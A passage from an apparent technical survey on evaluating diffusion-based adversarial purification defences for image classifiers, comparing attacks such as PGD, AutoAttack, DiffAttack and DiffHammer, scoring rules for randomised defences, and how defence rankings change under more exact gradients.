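| ADP, ℓ2 0.5 | Lee and Kim | 73.32% | 79.57% |
| DiffPure, ℓ∞ 8/255 | *ADBM* | 42.2% | 62.70% |
| DiffPure, ℓ2 1.0 | *ADBM* | 60.8% | 63.87% |

PGD was the stronger attack every time, by 17 to 26 points under the ℓ∞ limit. But Du and colleagues found the two attacks nearly equal with exact gradients. *ADBM* also used exact gradients and found a gap of 20 points, so gradient quality alone can't explain the difference.

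*ADBM* suggests that randomness interferes with how AutoAttack sets its step size. AutoAttack's gradient attacks are variants of PGD that begin with large steps. At fixed checkpoints, they count how many recent steps raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. Suppose every step truly raises the loss by 0.01, but each measurement of the loss has random error with standard deviation 0.1. The measured loss will then rise on only about 53% of steps, so the attack will halve its step size too early and return to a point whose measured loss may be high only by chance.

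An attack may also stop too early because the purifier failed by chance. Suppose the purifier fails on some picture 5% of the time. An attack that checks one purification at each of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one failure. If it stops at the first failure, the picture will still get the right label 95% of the time when the evaluator purifies it again. Kang and colleagues avoid this by continuing to attack pictures that the defence has already mislabelled.

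Two results fit these explanations. When Liu and colleagues scored AutoAttack on 20 purifications of each finished example, it did about as well as their short PGD attack. Kassis and colleagues got their 48.05% for DiffPure with only ten steps of AutoAttack, but they used 128 runs per step instead of 20, which makes the measured loss much less noisy. Neither result comes from a controlled test, because the gradient code and the images also differed from those in the table.

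Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers, and it is the better default when the evaluator can average only 10 or 20 runs. Two other well-known attacks, the optimisation-based C&W and DeepFool, were weaker still. *ADBM* tested both under the ℓ2 limit of 1.0, each with 1,000 steps and 20 runs per step. DiffPure kept 74.8% accuracy under C&W and 78.3% under DeepFool, compared with 60.8% under PGD.

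### Averaging outputs or averaging losses

Even with the ordinary classification loss, the attacker can either average the classifier's output probabilities over the runs and then compute the loss, or compute a loss for each run and average the losses. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, averaging the losses weights each run's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label on that run. Averaging the probabilities first makes the weights proportional to $p(1-p)$.

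For three runs with $p$ equal to 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, averaging the losses gives weights of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, so most of the weight goes to the last run, which the attacker has already won. Averaging the probabilities gives weights of about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, so nearly all the weight goes to the undecided middle run. Averaging the probabilities therefore suits an attacker who wants to change the label on as many runs as possible, but the gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident on every run.

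### DiffHammer and DiffAttack

Wang, Fu and colleagues built DiffHammer to favour runs that share a weakness, because they expected gradients from the other runs to push the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose raising a pixel increases the loss at a rate of 2 on three runs out of ten, and decreases it at a rate of 1 on the other seven. The average gradient is (3 × 2 − 7 × 1)/10 = −0.1, so PGD lowers the pixel. If no permitted change can cause a misclassification on those seven runs, the attacker should raise the pixel instead, to increase the loss on the other three.

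DiffAttack adds a loss part-way through the purifier, in case the classification gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. Kang and colleagues considered adding classifiers at intermediate steps, but an ordinary classifier can't read such noisy pictures, and training one for each noise level would be expensive. They chose a loss that needs no classifier:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb E_t\big[w(t)\,\mathbb E\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big].$$

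Here $x_t$ is the image as noise is added, $x'_t$ is the image at the same noise level as noise is removed, $d$ is a distance, and $w(t)$ is a weight. In the paper's tests, spreading the extra loss evenly over the steps worked better than applying it only to the first or last third.

Kang and colleagues also proved a bound suggesting that a large deviation is associated with a large error in the diffusion model's estimates. But the classifier may still label a bad reconstruction correctly, since the purifier might turn a cat into a different cat. Their main comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the extra loss either, because the other attacks also had worse gradients, which came from the adjoint method or BPDA.

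The attacks that Kassis and colleagues rebuilt with exact gradients give a fairer comparison. "Standard" in the table means AutoAttack without either addition. The evaluators tested each defence on 256 pictures and purified each attacked picture ten times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet.

| Defence | Picture counts as broken if | Standard | DiffAttack | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | any run fails | 17.19% | 15.63% | 10.16% |
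| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | the majority vote is wrong | 39.45% | 39.45% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | any run fails | 7.03% | 3.91% | 7.81% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | the majority vote is wrong | 16.80% | 14.45% | 25.39% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet (DeiT-S) | any run fails | 21.09% | 25.00% | – |
| DiffPure, ImageNet (DeiT-S) | the majority vote is wrong | 32.81% | 42.21% | – |

They conclude that neither addition helps and both can do harm. This is mostly fair for DiffAttack. It succeeded on a few more pictures with GDMP but about 24 fewer on ImageNet under the majority vote, possibly because the balance between its two losses suited one dataset better than the other.

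Kassis and colleagues judge DiffHammer too harshly. They attribute the differences in the "any run" scores to random variation, but on DiffPure DiffHammer broke 18 more pictures than the standard attack, which is a lot for two attacks on the same 256. The results also roughly fit DiffHammer's design. In the ten-run example, concentrating on the three weak runs breaks the picture if one failure is enough, but loses the majority vote by seven to three. Because DiffHammer targets shared weaknesses, it should do best when any failure counts, as it did on DiffPure, and may do badly under a majority vote, as it did on GDMP. The one exception is that it had no advantage on GDMP even when any failure counted.

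### What the theorem of Kassis and colleagues proves

Kassis and colleagues also argue against special losses on theoretical grounds. Their theorem concerns an attacker who purifies a picture many times, computes the exact gradient of the right label's probability on each run, and uses the average gradient to lower that probability. According to the theorem, this attacker changes the distribution of pictures the purifier produces so that misclassification becomes more likely on average. They conclude that accurate gradients alone can steer the purifier's output toward misclassification, and that additions like those in DiffHammer and DiffAttack are unnecessary.

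The proof writes the average probability of the right label in two ways. In the first, the attacked picture $x$ determines how likely each purified picture is, and the classifier's verdict on any given purified picture is fixed. Changing $x$ can then affect the average only by changing which pictures come out. In the second, the purified picture $\hat x_0$ is a function of $x$ and of random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on $x$. If everything is smooth enough, the gradient can move inside the average:

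$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E\big[M^y(\hat x_0)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_x M^y(\hat x_0)\big],$$

where $M^y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the right label. The right-hand side is what EOT estimates, with an error that shrinks as $N$ grows.

Kassis and colleagues assume that the functions involved have continuous second derivatives. This is stricter than necessary, because the gradient of the average output still equals the average of the gradients for a classifier with ordinary ReLU bends, which doesn't satisfy the assumption. The equality fails when a purifier's output jumps, as it does in the original energy-based defence of Hill and colleagues wherever two linear pieces of the energy function meet. The gradient of any single run misses these jumps, but the average output depends on them because moving the input changes how often the noisy picture lands on each side. Averaging more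 runs therefore makes EOT converge to the wrong gradient for that defence.

The theorem is sound for smooth purifiers, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The proof uses nothing specific to diffusion models and would apply equally to a defence that adds noise and blurs the image, so it can't show that diffusion purifiers are especially easy to steer. The theorem describes the attack as modifying the purifier's parameters, but the attack changes only the input. Kassis and colleagues also say that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier", although the gradient passes through both.

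The theorem also doesn't settle the dispute over losses. It identifies the direction in which the average probability falls fastest from the current point. It doesn't show that following this direction for 100 steps leads to the best permitted picture, or that the average is the right target when one failure is enough for the attack to succeed. In the ten-run example, the average is still −0.1 even though every gradient is exact. The case against DiffAttack and DiffHammer therefore has to rest on the experiments.

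### Checking that the attack has converged

The simplest check is to follow the attack's progress on noise that it doesn't use. The evaluator sets aside, say, 64 random seeds, purifies the current picture with the same seeds every 20 steps, and records the loss and the share of correct labels. Reusing the seeds removes most of the random variation between checkpoints, and the attack can't fit to them because it never uses them. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early, as the ten-step attacks did in the compression tests by Räber and colleagues.

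The next check increases the attack's budget, as *ADBM* did, but also changes the step size. One trial doubles the runs per step, another doubles the steps at half the step size, and a third does both. The third trial matters because a noisy gradient can hide the benefit of extra steps. Using the same images in every trial makes a small improvement easier to detect. A few restarts from random points within the perturbation limit then show whether the attack keeps getting stuck in different places.

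The first-order stationary condition estimates how much more loss an attack could gain. With a random defence, noise in the gradient keeps this estimate above zero even at the best permitted picture, so the evaluator should compute it from a gradient averaged over many runs and check whether it keeps shrinking as the number of runs grows.

A flat curve means only that a larger budget won't improve that one attack. A different loss may still break more pictures, as DiffHammer did on DiffPure. An evaluator with enough compute should run a second attack with a different loss on the pictures that survive, and score every finished example on fresh noise so that a single lucky run during the attack doesn't count as a success.

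## Scoring a defence whose answers are random

When an attack on a purification defence ends, the evaluator has one altered version of each test picture. Because the purifier is random, the classifier may label that picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. To calculate robust accuracy, the evaluator must decide how many times to purify each picture and how to judge from the resulting labels whether the defence succeeded on it. The same attack can give very different scores depending on these choices.

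### Five scoring rules

Suppose the evaluator tests $S$ pictures and purifies each one $N$ times, where each run is called a purification replicate. Let $c_{ij}$ be the label that picture $j$ gets on run $i$, and $y_j$ the right label. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if $c_{ij} = y_j$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Let $f_k(\hat x_{ij})$ be the logit for class $k$ when the classifier is given picture $j$ after run $i$.

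| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purification | $\frac1S\sum_j r_{1j}$ | share of pictures correct on one run |
| Average | $\frac{1}{NS}\sum_j\sum_i r_{ij}$ | share of all runs that are correct |
| Worst-of-N | $\frac1S\sum_j\min_i r_{ij}$ | share of pictures correct on every run |
| Majority-vote | $\frac1S\sum_j\mathbf 1[\mathrm{mode}_i\,c_{ij}=y_j]$ | share of pictures whose most common label is right |
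| Averaged-logit | $\frac1S\sum_j\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_k\frac1N\sum_i f_k(\hat x_{ij})=y_j\big]$ | share of pictures correct after averaging the logits |

Most early papers on purification used the first rule. Wang, Fu and colleagues reported the second and third, Kassis and colleagues proposed the fourth, and Du and colleagues used the fifth, with 50 runs.

The single-purification and average scores have the same expected value, but the average is less noisy. Kassis and colleagues object that a few fragile pictures can dominate the average, but each picture contributes at most $1/S$ to it. They also call single purification statistically invalid. One try is weak evidence about any one picture, but over a whole test set single purification gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of how often one try succeeds.

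A majority vote and an average of the logits usually pick the same label, but not always. Suppose the right label's logit is 1 higher than its only serious rival's on two runs and 5 lower on a third. The right label wins the vote two to one but loses on the averaged logits, where its margin is −1.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers placed in front of a vision-language model. It calls one random purification a "draw" and the rule that turns draws into a score a "readout". The readouts include a vote, a mean score and a mean logit, and each defence gets whichever one gives it the highest clean accuracy on a set of development inputs. This is a sensible way to deploy a defence, but a table may then compare one purifier under a vote with another under an average.

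### A picture that fails one time in five

Take an attacked picture that the defence mislabels on 20% of runs, with each run independent of the others. One try succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. To win a majority vote of eleven runs, the attack needs at least six errors:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{11-k}\approx 0.012.$$

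The attack therefore succeeds against the vote about 1% of the time. Even this rate holds only if all the wrong runs give the same label. If they give different labels, the right label can win with fewer than six votes.

The same calculation for other failure rates gives these chances of success for the attack:

| Failure rate per run | One try | At least one of ten | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
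| 1% | 1% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 1% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 75% |

A majority vote protects pictures that fail on less than half of the runs, but it makes failure more likely for those that fail on more than half.

The choice of rule can therefore change which of two defences ranks higher. Suppose defence A mislabels each attacked picture on a random 20% of runs, while defence B mislabels the same 30% of pictures on every run and no others. B scores 70% under every rule. A scores 80% on average and about 99% under a vote of eleven, but 11% under worst-of-ten.

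Under Wang, Fu and colleagues' PGD attack on CIFAR-10, DiffPure beat GDMP on the average score, 52.73% to 49.41%, but lost on worst-of-ten, 31.05% to 36.91%. The same reversal occurred under three of their other attacks, including DiffHammer. Publishing only one of the two scores would have hidden it. Kassis and colleagues later used corrected gradients and found DiffPure ahead under both worst-of-ten and a majority vote, so the reversal may not persist for these two defences.

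### What happens with more runs

Kassis and colleagues scored DiffPure and GDMP with 1, 10 and 128 runs per picture, using AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Runs | DiffPure, worst-of-N | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst-of-N | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

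With 128 runs, the choice of rule changes each defence's score by about 30 points. In the last row, the attacker also averaged gradients over 128 runs instead of 10. This should have helped the attack, but both majority-vote scores rose. Voting also raised DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 89.06% with one run to 92.19% with 128.

The first row may not be a single-purification result. Kassis and colleagues report exactly the same two scores for the same classifier, 35.16% and 8.59%, in a separate test where the attack took 20 steps and any failure in 20 final purifications counted against the defence. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the row comes from that test, the true figures for a single purification would probably be higher.

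Du and colleagues measured how much a score varies from one trial to the next. They ran three trials on the same 60 pictures with DiffPure as the defence:

| Runs per picture | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 1.67 points |

Each of the 60 pictures counts for 1.67 points, so with 50 runs the trials differed by only a picture or two. Three trials are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, but a ten-point difference between two single-run scores for the same defence is striking. The spread between trials also leaves out the uncertainty from testing only 60 pictures.

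Averaging the logits over fifty runs reduces their noise about sevenfold. That is enough to settle the label when the correct class is clearly ahead or behind, but the label of a borderline picture can still change if the fifty runs are repeated.

Averaging doesn't always favour the defender. Du and colleagues scored each finished attack with one run and with 50:

| Defence | Attack | 1 run | 50 runs |
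|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA, ℓ∞ | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| DiffPure | exact gradient, ℓ2 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| DiffPure | exact gradient, ℓ∞ | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DDPM purifier | exact gradient, ℓ∞ | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| Smooth energy-based purifier | exact gradient, ℓ∞ | 8.43% | 6.08% |

Averaging raised the score against the weaker attacks, where most errors were occasional, and lowered it against the stronger ones, where many pictures failed on most runs. It therefore widens the gap between scores under weak and strong attacks. It can also widen the gap between defences. Under the strong ℓ∞ attack, DiffPure scored 2 points higher than the DDPM purifier with one run and more than 6 points higher with 50.

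Scoring with many runs takes less computation than attacking, because it needs no gradients. Du and colleagues save the finished examples and purify them again in a separate program. For the energy-based purifier, this took 27 seconds per picture, while repeating the full evaluation took 13 minutes. Other researchers can also apply a different scoring rule to the saved pictures without repeating the attack.

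### Stopping at the first random failure

Checking the label at every step of an attack and recording a success at the first error overstates the attack's success rate. The check is convenient because the attack already has to purify the image at each step to compute its gradient.

An attack on a randomised defence can succeed by luck. Over 100 steps, even a defence that rarely mislabels a picture will probably do so at least once, and the evaluator then counts the defence as broken on that picture.

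The attack may also have barely begun when the first error occurs. Du and colleagues plotted the loss for one picture and found it much lower at the first error than at later steps. It levelled off only after about 20 steps. An example saved at the first error is therefore weaker than the one the attack would have produced by continuing.

Running a random defence again on saved adversarial examples can change its score considerably. Du and colleagues describe DiffAttack's reported accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure as a result from the attack stage. When they purified the saved examples again, accuracy was 55.49% with one run and 61.57% with 50. For a purifier based on DDPM, accuracy rose from the reported 54.69% to 64.70% with one run and 67.65% with 50.

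Counting lucky failures can explain only the first part of each rise, since going from one run to 50 changes the scoring rule. The reported and repeated tests probably also used different pictures, which could account for a few points. Still, a rise of nearly 15 points is larger than many of the gaps between defences in published rankings.

The same problem affects worst-of-N scores computed during the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues check ten purifications at every step and keep the lowest robustness. They argue that no information leaks, because each check uses noise new to the attack. Each check is fair by itself, but the lowest of 150 noisy checks tends to underestimate robustness.

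Kassis and colleagues also check ten purifications per step and stop at the first success, which can mean up to 1,000 purifications over 100 steps. With that many, a picture that fails on 1% of runs is almost certain to count as broken, although submitting it ten times would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated checks also weaken a majority vote. If a picture fails on 20% of runs, a vote over eleven runs is wrong about 1.2% of the time, but the chance of at least one wrong vote in 100 steps is 69%. This may partly explain why the majority-vote scores rose so much between 10 and 128 runs.

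Their own results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. DiffPure scored 35.16% when they tested 20 fresh purifications of each finished example, and 17.19% when they tested ten at every step. The second attack also ran for 100 steps instead of 20, so scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. The 17.19% is clearly not the chance that a finished example survives ten submissions. To estimate that chance, the evaluator has to let the attack finish and then purify the result with noise that wasn't used to choose it.

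### Should one failure count?

The case for counting any failure is that a real attacker may be able to submit the same picture again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradients, only a way to see whether each attempt worked. If the defence labels a picture correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows unless $p$ is 1. A deterministic defence gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture doesn't help the attacker.

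They tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote on the labels. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, then compared drawing fresh noise for every prediction with reusing one fixed set. As the number of attempts grew, the random version always did worse than the fixed one, even with the usual 100 copies per vote, so voting slows an attacker who keeps trying but doesn't stop the attack.

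Wang, Fu and colleagues give logging in as an example, where one success is enough and the system allows a limited number of attempts. In their test of DiffPure, 46.3% of the pictures failed on some runs and passed on others. Single purification put robust accuracy at 59.6%, compared with 41.7% for ten submissions. (The paper attaches the two figures to the opposite symbols, but they fit its claim of overestimation only this way round.)

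They also prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ submissions needs at least $M$ purifications per picture. For the picture that fails 20% of the time, a single purification suggests an 80% chance of survival on average, whereas the chance of surviving ten submissions is 11%. With enough runs, one set of results can cover every smaller number of submissions. If $k$ of $N$ runs are correct, the estimate is

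$$\binom{k}{M}\bigg/\binom{N}{M}.$$

For example, 80 correct runs out of 100 give an estimate of 9.5% for surviving ten submissions, close to the true 10.7%.

Du and colleagues instead treat the defence as a fixed classifier whose output is the average over infinitely many purifications, which they approximate with 50 runs. On this view, a chance failure is measurement noise and only weak evidence that the attacker found a harmful change to the picture.

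Wang, Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure classified unattacked pictures correctly in 90.98% of runs, but only 76.56% of the pictures were classified correctly in all ten runs. For GDMP, the figures were 93.26% and 83.79%. An attacker who submits each unchanged picture ten times would therefore get at least one error from DiffPure on 23% of pictures. Kassis and colleagues report their worst-of-N scores next to clean accuracy from a single run, which makes the attacker's changes look responsible for these errors too. Worst-of-N scores should be reported with clean accuracy computed by the same rule.

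But most of these papers didn't propose the classifier that Du and colleagues score. DiffPure purifies an input once and classifies the result. If the deployed system does that, a picture that is misclassified on 20% of runs has a 20% chance of fooling it on each attempt, even if an average of 50 runs would reliably label the picture correctly.

The right rule therefore depends on how the system works and what the attacker can do:

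- **One purification and one attempt.** The average score fits a system that purifies once and blocks the sender after a failed attempt. It gives the chance that the system labels a picture correctly.
- **One purification and a fixed number of attempts.** Worst-of-N fits a login system, with $N$ equal to the number of attempts allowed.
- **Unlimited attempts.** Kassis and colleagues mention filters for spam, phishing and child abuse material, where attackers can retry freely. Worst-of-N tends to zero here for almost any random defence, so it can't separate a good one from a bad one. The failure rate per attempt is more useful. At 20% an attacker needs five attempts on average, and at 0.1% a thousand.
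- **Many purifications per answer.** The majority-vote or averaged-logit score fits a system that really does vote or average, if the evaluator uses the same number of runs as the system.

Voting can add little time. On a large GPU, Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds for one purification, 6.54 seconds for ten in parallel and 26.53 seconds for 128. They want the majority vote to become the standard for both deployment and evaluation. That makes sense for systems that adopt it, but if the system draws new noise for each vote, an attacker can still resubmit the same picture in the hope that one vote goes wrong. If the defence misclassifies a picture on 20% of runs, an attacker who submits it 100 times to an eleven-run vote has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

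### Fixing the randomness

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, or at least testing a deterministic version alongside the random one. Fixing the noise stops an attacker from gaining from repeated attempts, but it removes the mathematical guarantee that randomized smoothing provides. An attacker who knows the fixed noise can also design a change to the input specifically for it.

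In their test of DiffPure, this risk looked modest. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when the defence alternated between two noise seeds, and 67% with a single seed. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, got a very different result. They used a version of the defence built on DDPM, and fixed the random seeds for both the noise added at the start and the noise added during denoising. The attack and the final test used the same seeds. PGD could then follow the gradient of exactly the function on which they scored it, with no need for EOT. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, they found:

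| Noise | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh on every run | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% |
| Fixed and known to the attacker | 85.8% | 23.7% | – |

Fixing the noise barely changed clean accuracy but cut robust accuracy under PGD by about 48 points. When Liu and Wei made adversarial examples for one fixed set of noise and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4%, so the attack depended heavily on knowing the noise. On ImageNet, where they couldn't compute the full gradient and used BPDA, accuracy fell from 63.7% with fresh noise to 29.5% with fixed noise.

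The 67% from Lucas and colleagues probably reflects a weak attack. Their 88% for the random version is almost the same as DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked pictures, so the attack had hardly any effect on it. They ran the defence's published code, and the original DiffPure attack used the adjoint method. They also describe the initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure, but its denoising steps add noise too, so their test may have left some of the randomness in place.

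Liu and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest of the measured gain to gradient masking caused by randomness. The first half of this needs the usual caution, as 23.7% is an upper bound like any other attack result. The second half goes too far. Unpredictable noise can protect a picture even when the attacker's gradients are perfect, because the attacker has to choose one change before the defence draws its noise. In symbols, with $\xi$ for the noise and $x'$ for the attacked picture,

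$$\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\min_{x'}\mathbf 1[c_\xi(x')=y]\Big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[\mathbf 1[c_\xi(x')=y]\big].$$

The left side is accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise, and the right side is accuracy against one who doesn't and gets a single try. Suppose the purifier has three equally likely noise draws, and a different change to the picture defeats each one. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who doesn't succeeds only a third of the time, even with a better gradient.

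The drop to 23.7% therefore reflects both real protection from unpredictability and attacks that failed to find the best change. Their EOT attack was fairly weak, since it left 59.3% accuracy and used what Liu and Wei call a relatively small number of samples. Stronger attacks on DiffPure with fresh noise have cut its accuracy to between 40% and 50%, which suggests attack failure caused a good part of the gap. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap a better attack could remove.

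With the noise fixed, every run gives the same answer, so all five scoring rules give the same score and purifiers are easier to compare. Liu and Wei found that a purifier that skips the initial noising kept 34.9% accuracy, compared with 23.7% for the standard design and 10.9% for one whose denoising steps add no noise. This ranking holds for an attacker who knows the noise, but it may differ for one who doesn't.

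## How the order of defences changes with the gradient

Better gradients have lowered the scores of nearly every purifier that researchers have re-tested. Some scores fell much further than others, and several defences changed places, so readers can no longer use the old rankings.

A published score is the sum of a defence's true robustness $r$ and an error $e$, which is the share of pictures that a better attack would have broken. Suppose defence A is truly more robust than defence B. The published table will put B first if

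$$e_B-e_A>r_A-r_B.$$

For example, suppose defences A and B have true robustness of 40% and 30%. An attack that overestimates A by 20 points and B by 35 gives them 60% and 65%, which reverses their order. An attack that overestimates both by 35 points gives them 75% and 65%, which is less accurate overall but keeps the correct order.

Nobody knows $r$, so an evaluator cannot measure $e$ directly, but can measure how far each defence's score drops when a stronger attack replaces a weaker one. Two defences change places when the leader's drop exceeds its rival's by more than the original lead.

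### Four defences under two gradients

Lee and Kim attacked four defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first with BPDA and then with gradients computed through the defence. Three were the purifiers DiffPure, GDMP and ADP. The fourth, DISCO, is a deterministic network that estimates the original colour of each pixel.

| Defence | BPDA | Gradient through the defence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% | 34.61 |
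| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | 51.53 |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% | 33.43 |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% | 47.18 |

GDMP led ADP by 8.68 points under BPDA but trailed it by 9.42 under the better gradient, because its score dropped 18.10 points more than ADP's. DISCO is the only one of the four defences whose exact error under BPDA is known. Its score fell from 47.18% to zero under the better gradient, and true robustness can't be lower than zero, so the whole 47.18% was error.

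Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It compares the number of pairs of defences that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, with the number they put in opposite orders, $D$. For $n$ defences,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four defences make six pairs, and only GDMP and ADP changed places, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With so few defences, this is weak evidence of agreement, because four of the 24 possible orders would score at least as high, and a random order would therefore do as well one time in six. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so an 18-point swing counts the same as a swap between two nearly tied defences.

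ADP takes at most eight purification steps, so Lee and Kim could compute its exact gradient, and they did the same for DISCO. For DiffPure and GDMP, their improved gradient was still an approximation, computed with a surrogate process. An exact gradient would probably lower GDMP's score further, so GDMP would probably still rank below ADP.

DiffPure's 13-point lead over ADP needs more checking, since the surrogate may have overstated DiffPure's robustness. *ADBM* used exact gradients with the same number of attack steps and random runs, and DiffPure scored 45.83%. ADP scored 33.48% with one classifier and 37.11% with a larger one, so DiffPure still ranks ahead.

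The lead of Lee and Kim's own purifier is less secure. They report 55.82% for it, nine points above DiffPure, but an exact-gradient attack could plausibly erase that lead. The purifier runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, with 470 denoising steps in all, and combines ten runs. The strongest surrogate they tried against it had only seven denoising steps, whereas the one for DiffPure used 20 steps to approximate 100. The six surrogates they tried against their purifier gave scores from 55.82% to 62.73%, so the choice of surrogate alone changed the result by seven points.

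### Guidance as a test case

Lee and Kim also compared three versions of GDMP that differed only in guidance, which keeps the purified picture close to the input. One version had no guidance, and the other two measured closeness by mean squared error (MSE) or by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
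| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| MSE | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

SSIM adds six points of ordinary accuracy, but under the surrogate gradient it lowers robustness by more than 31 points. A designer who saw only the first two columns of scores would choose it, because there it seems to lower robustness very little. Only one of the three pairs changes order, which gives a tau of 0.33, but the more important change is from a near tie to a very large gap.

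The likely reason is that guidance makes the output follow the input more closely. This preserves the content of ordinary pictures but gives the attacker more control over the result. BPDA ignores the purifier's derivatives, so it can't exploit that control. If the surrogate attack also left out the guidance terms, as Kassis and colleagues report, it made the two guided versions look more robust than they are, and the true gap may be wider still.

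Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, call the conclusion that guidance lowers robustness a misunderstanding. They argue that guided and unguided purifiers perform differently across settings. This is a fair objection to that conclusion as a general claim, but it doesn't justify the ranking under BPDA, because the surrogate attack was run on the same purifiers at the same settings.

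The DiffAP paper claims a lead of more than 20 points under strong attack for its own guided purifier, which draws entirely fresh noise at each denoising step. In at least some of the paper's tests, the attacker used five denoising steps against a defence that used 100. When Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure, accuracy was 16 points higher with their four-step surrogate than with their 20-step one. An error of that size would account for most of a 20-point lead if it affected DiffAP much more than its rivals.

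Zhang and colleagues also found that robust accuracy rose steadily as they replaced more of the old noise with fresh noise. They credit the extra randomness with making the purifier more robust. Part of the rise may instead come from a weaker attack, since more randomness in the purifier also makes the attacker's averaged gradient noisier.

### Defences that did worse than no defence

The simplest ranking compares the same classifier with and without a defence. The SODEF defence adds a block to a classifier, and this block processes its input according to a differential equation. The designers chose the equation so that neighbouring points flow towards a stable point, hoping that a slightly altered picture would end up in the same place as the original.

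Lee and Kim report that the classifier alone kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, it kept 57.76% when the attacker used the adjoint method and 49.28% when the attacker used ordinary backpropagation. SODEF therefore seemed to add about four points of robustness but actually reduced it by more than four. An attack on the bare classifier doesn't need an approximate gradient, so the adjoint method's approximation could only favour SODEF.

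Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier produced a similar reversal. Nie and colleagues had found with the adjoint method that the combination improved robustness. Lee and Kim found the opposite:

| Adversarially trained classifier | No purifier | Purifier, less noise | Purifier, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Stronger classifier, trained with generated pictures | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

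The purifier in this test took only five denoising steps, which let the attacker compute its gradient directly. But using so few steps may damage the pictures. *ADBM* found that cutting a DDPM-type purifier from 100 steps to five lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 90.49% to 68.75%. Some of the loss in the table may therefore come from poor purification. The SODEF result is clearer evidence that a defence can reduce robustness while appearing to increase it.

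Comparisons between purification and adversarial training have changed in the same way. With the adjoint method, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 70.64%, seven points above that of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in Lee and Kim's table (63.38%). Under their surrogate attack, DiffPure scored nearly 17 points below that classifier. The classifier's score didn't need correcting because evaluators had always used its exact gradient.

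On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim found nearly equal robust accuracy for DiffPure (38.71%) and the best adversarially trained classifier (39.11%). Using exact gradients and 50 attack steps instead of 20, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 24% with a single purification. They tested only 100 images, but these seem to have been easy, since the undefended classifier got 90% of them right. The near tie was probably due largely to the weaker attack.

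### An order that held

Du and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of gradients across purifiers. They used the same 510 CIFAR-10 pictures, the same classifier, and attacks with 100 steps and 20 random runs per step. They averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each finished adversarial example.

| Purifier | ℓ∞, BPDA | ℓ∞, exact | Drop | ℓ2, BPDA | ℓ2, exact | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
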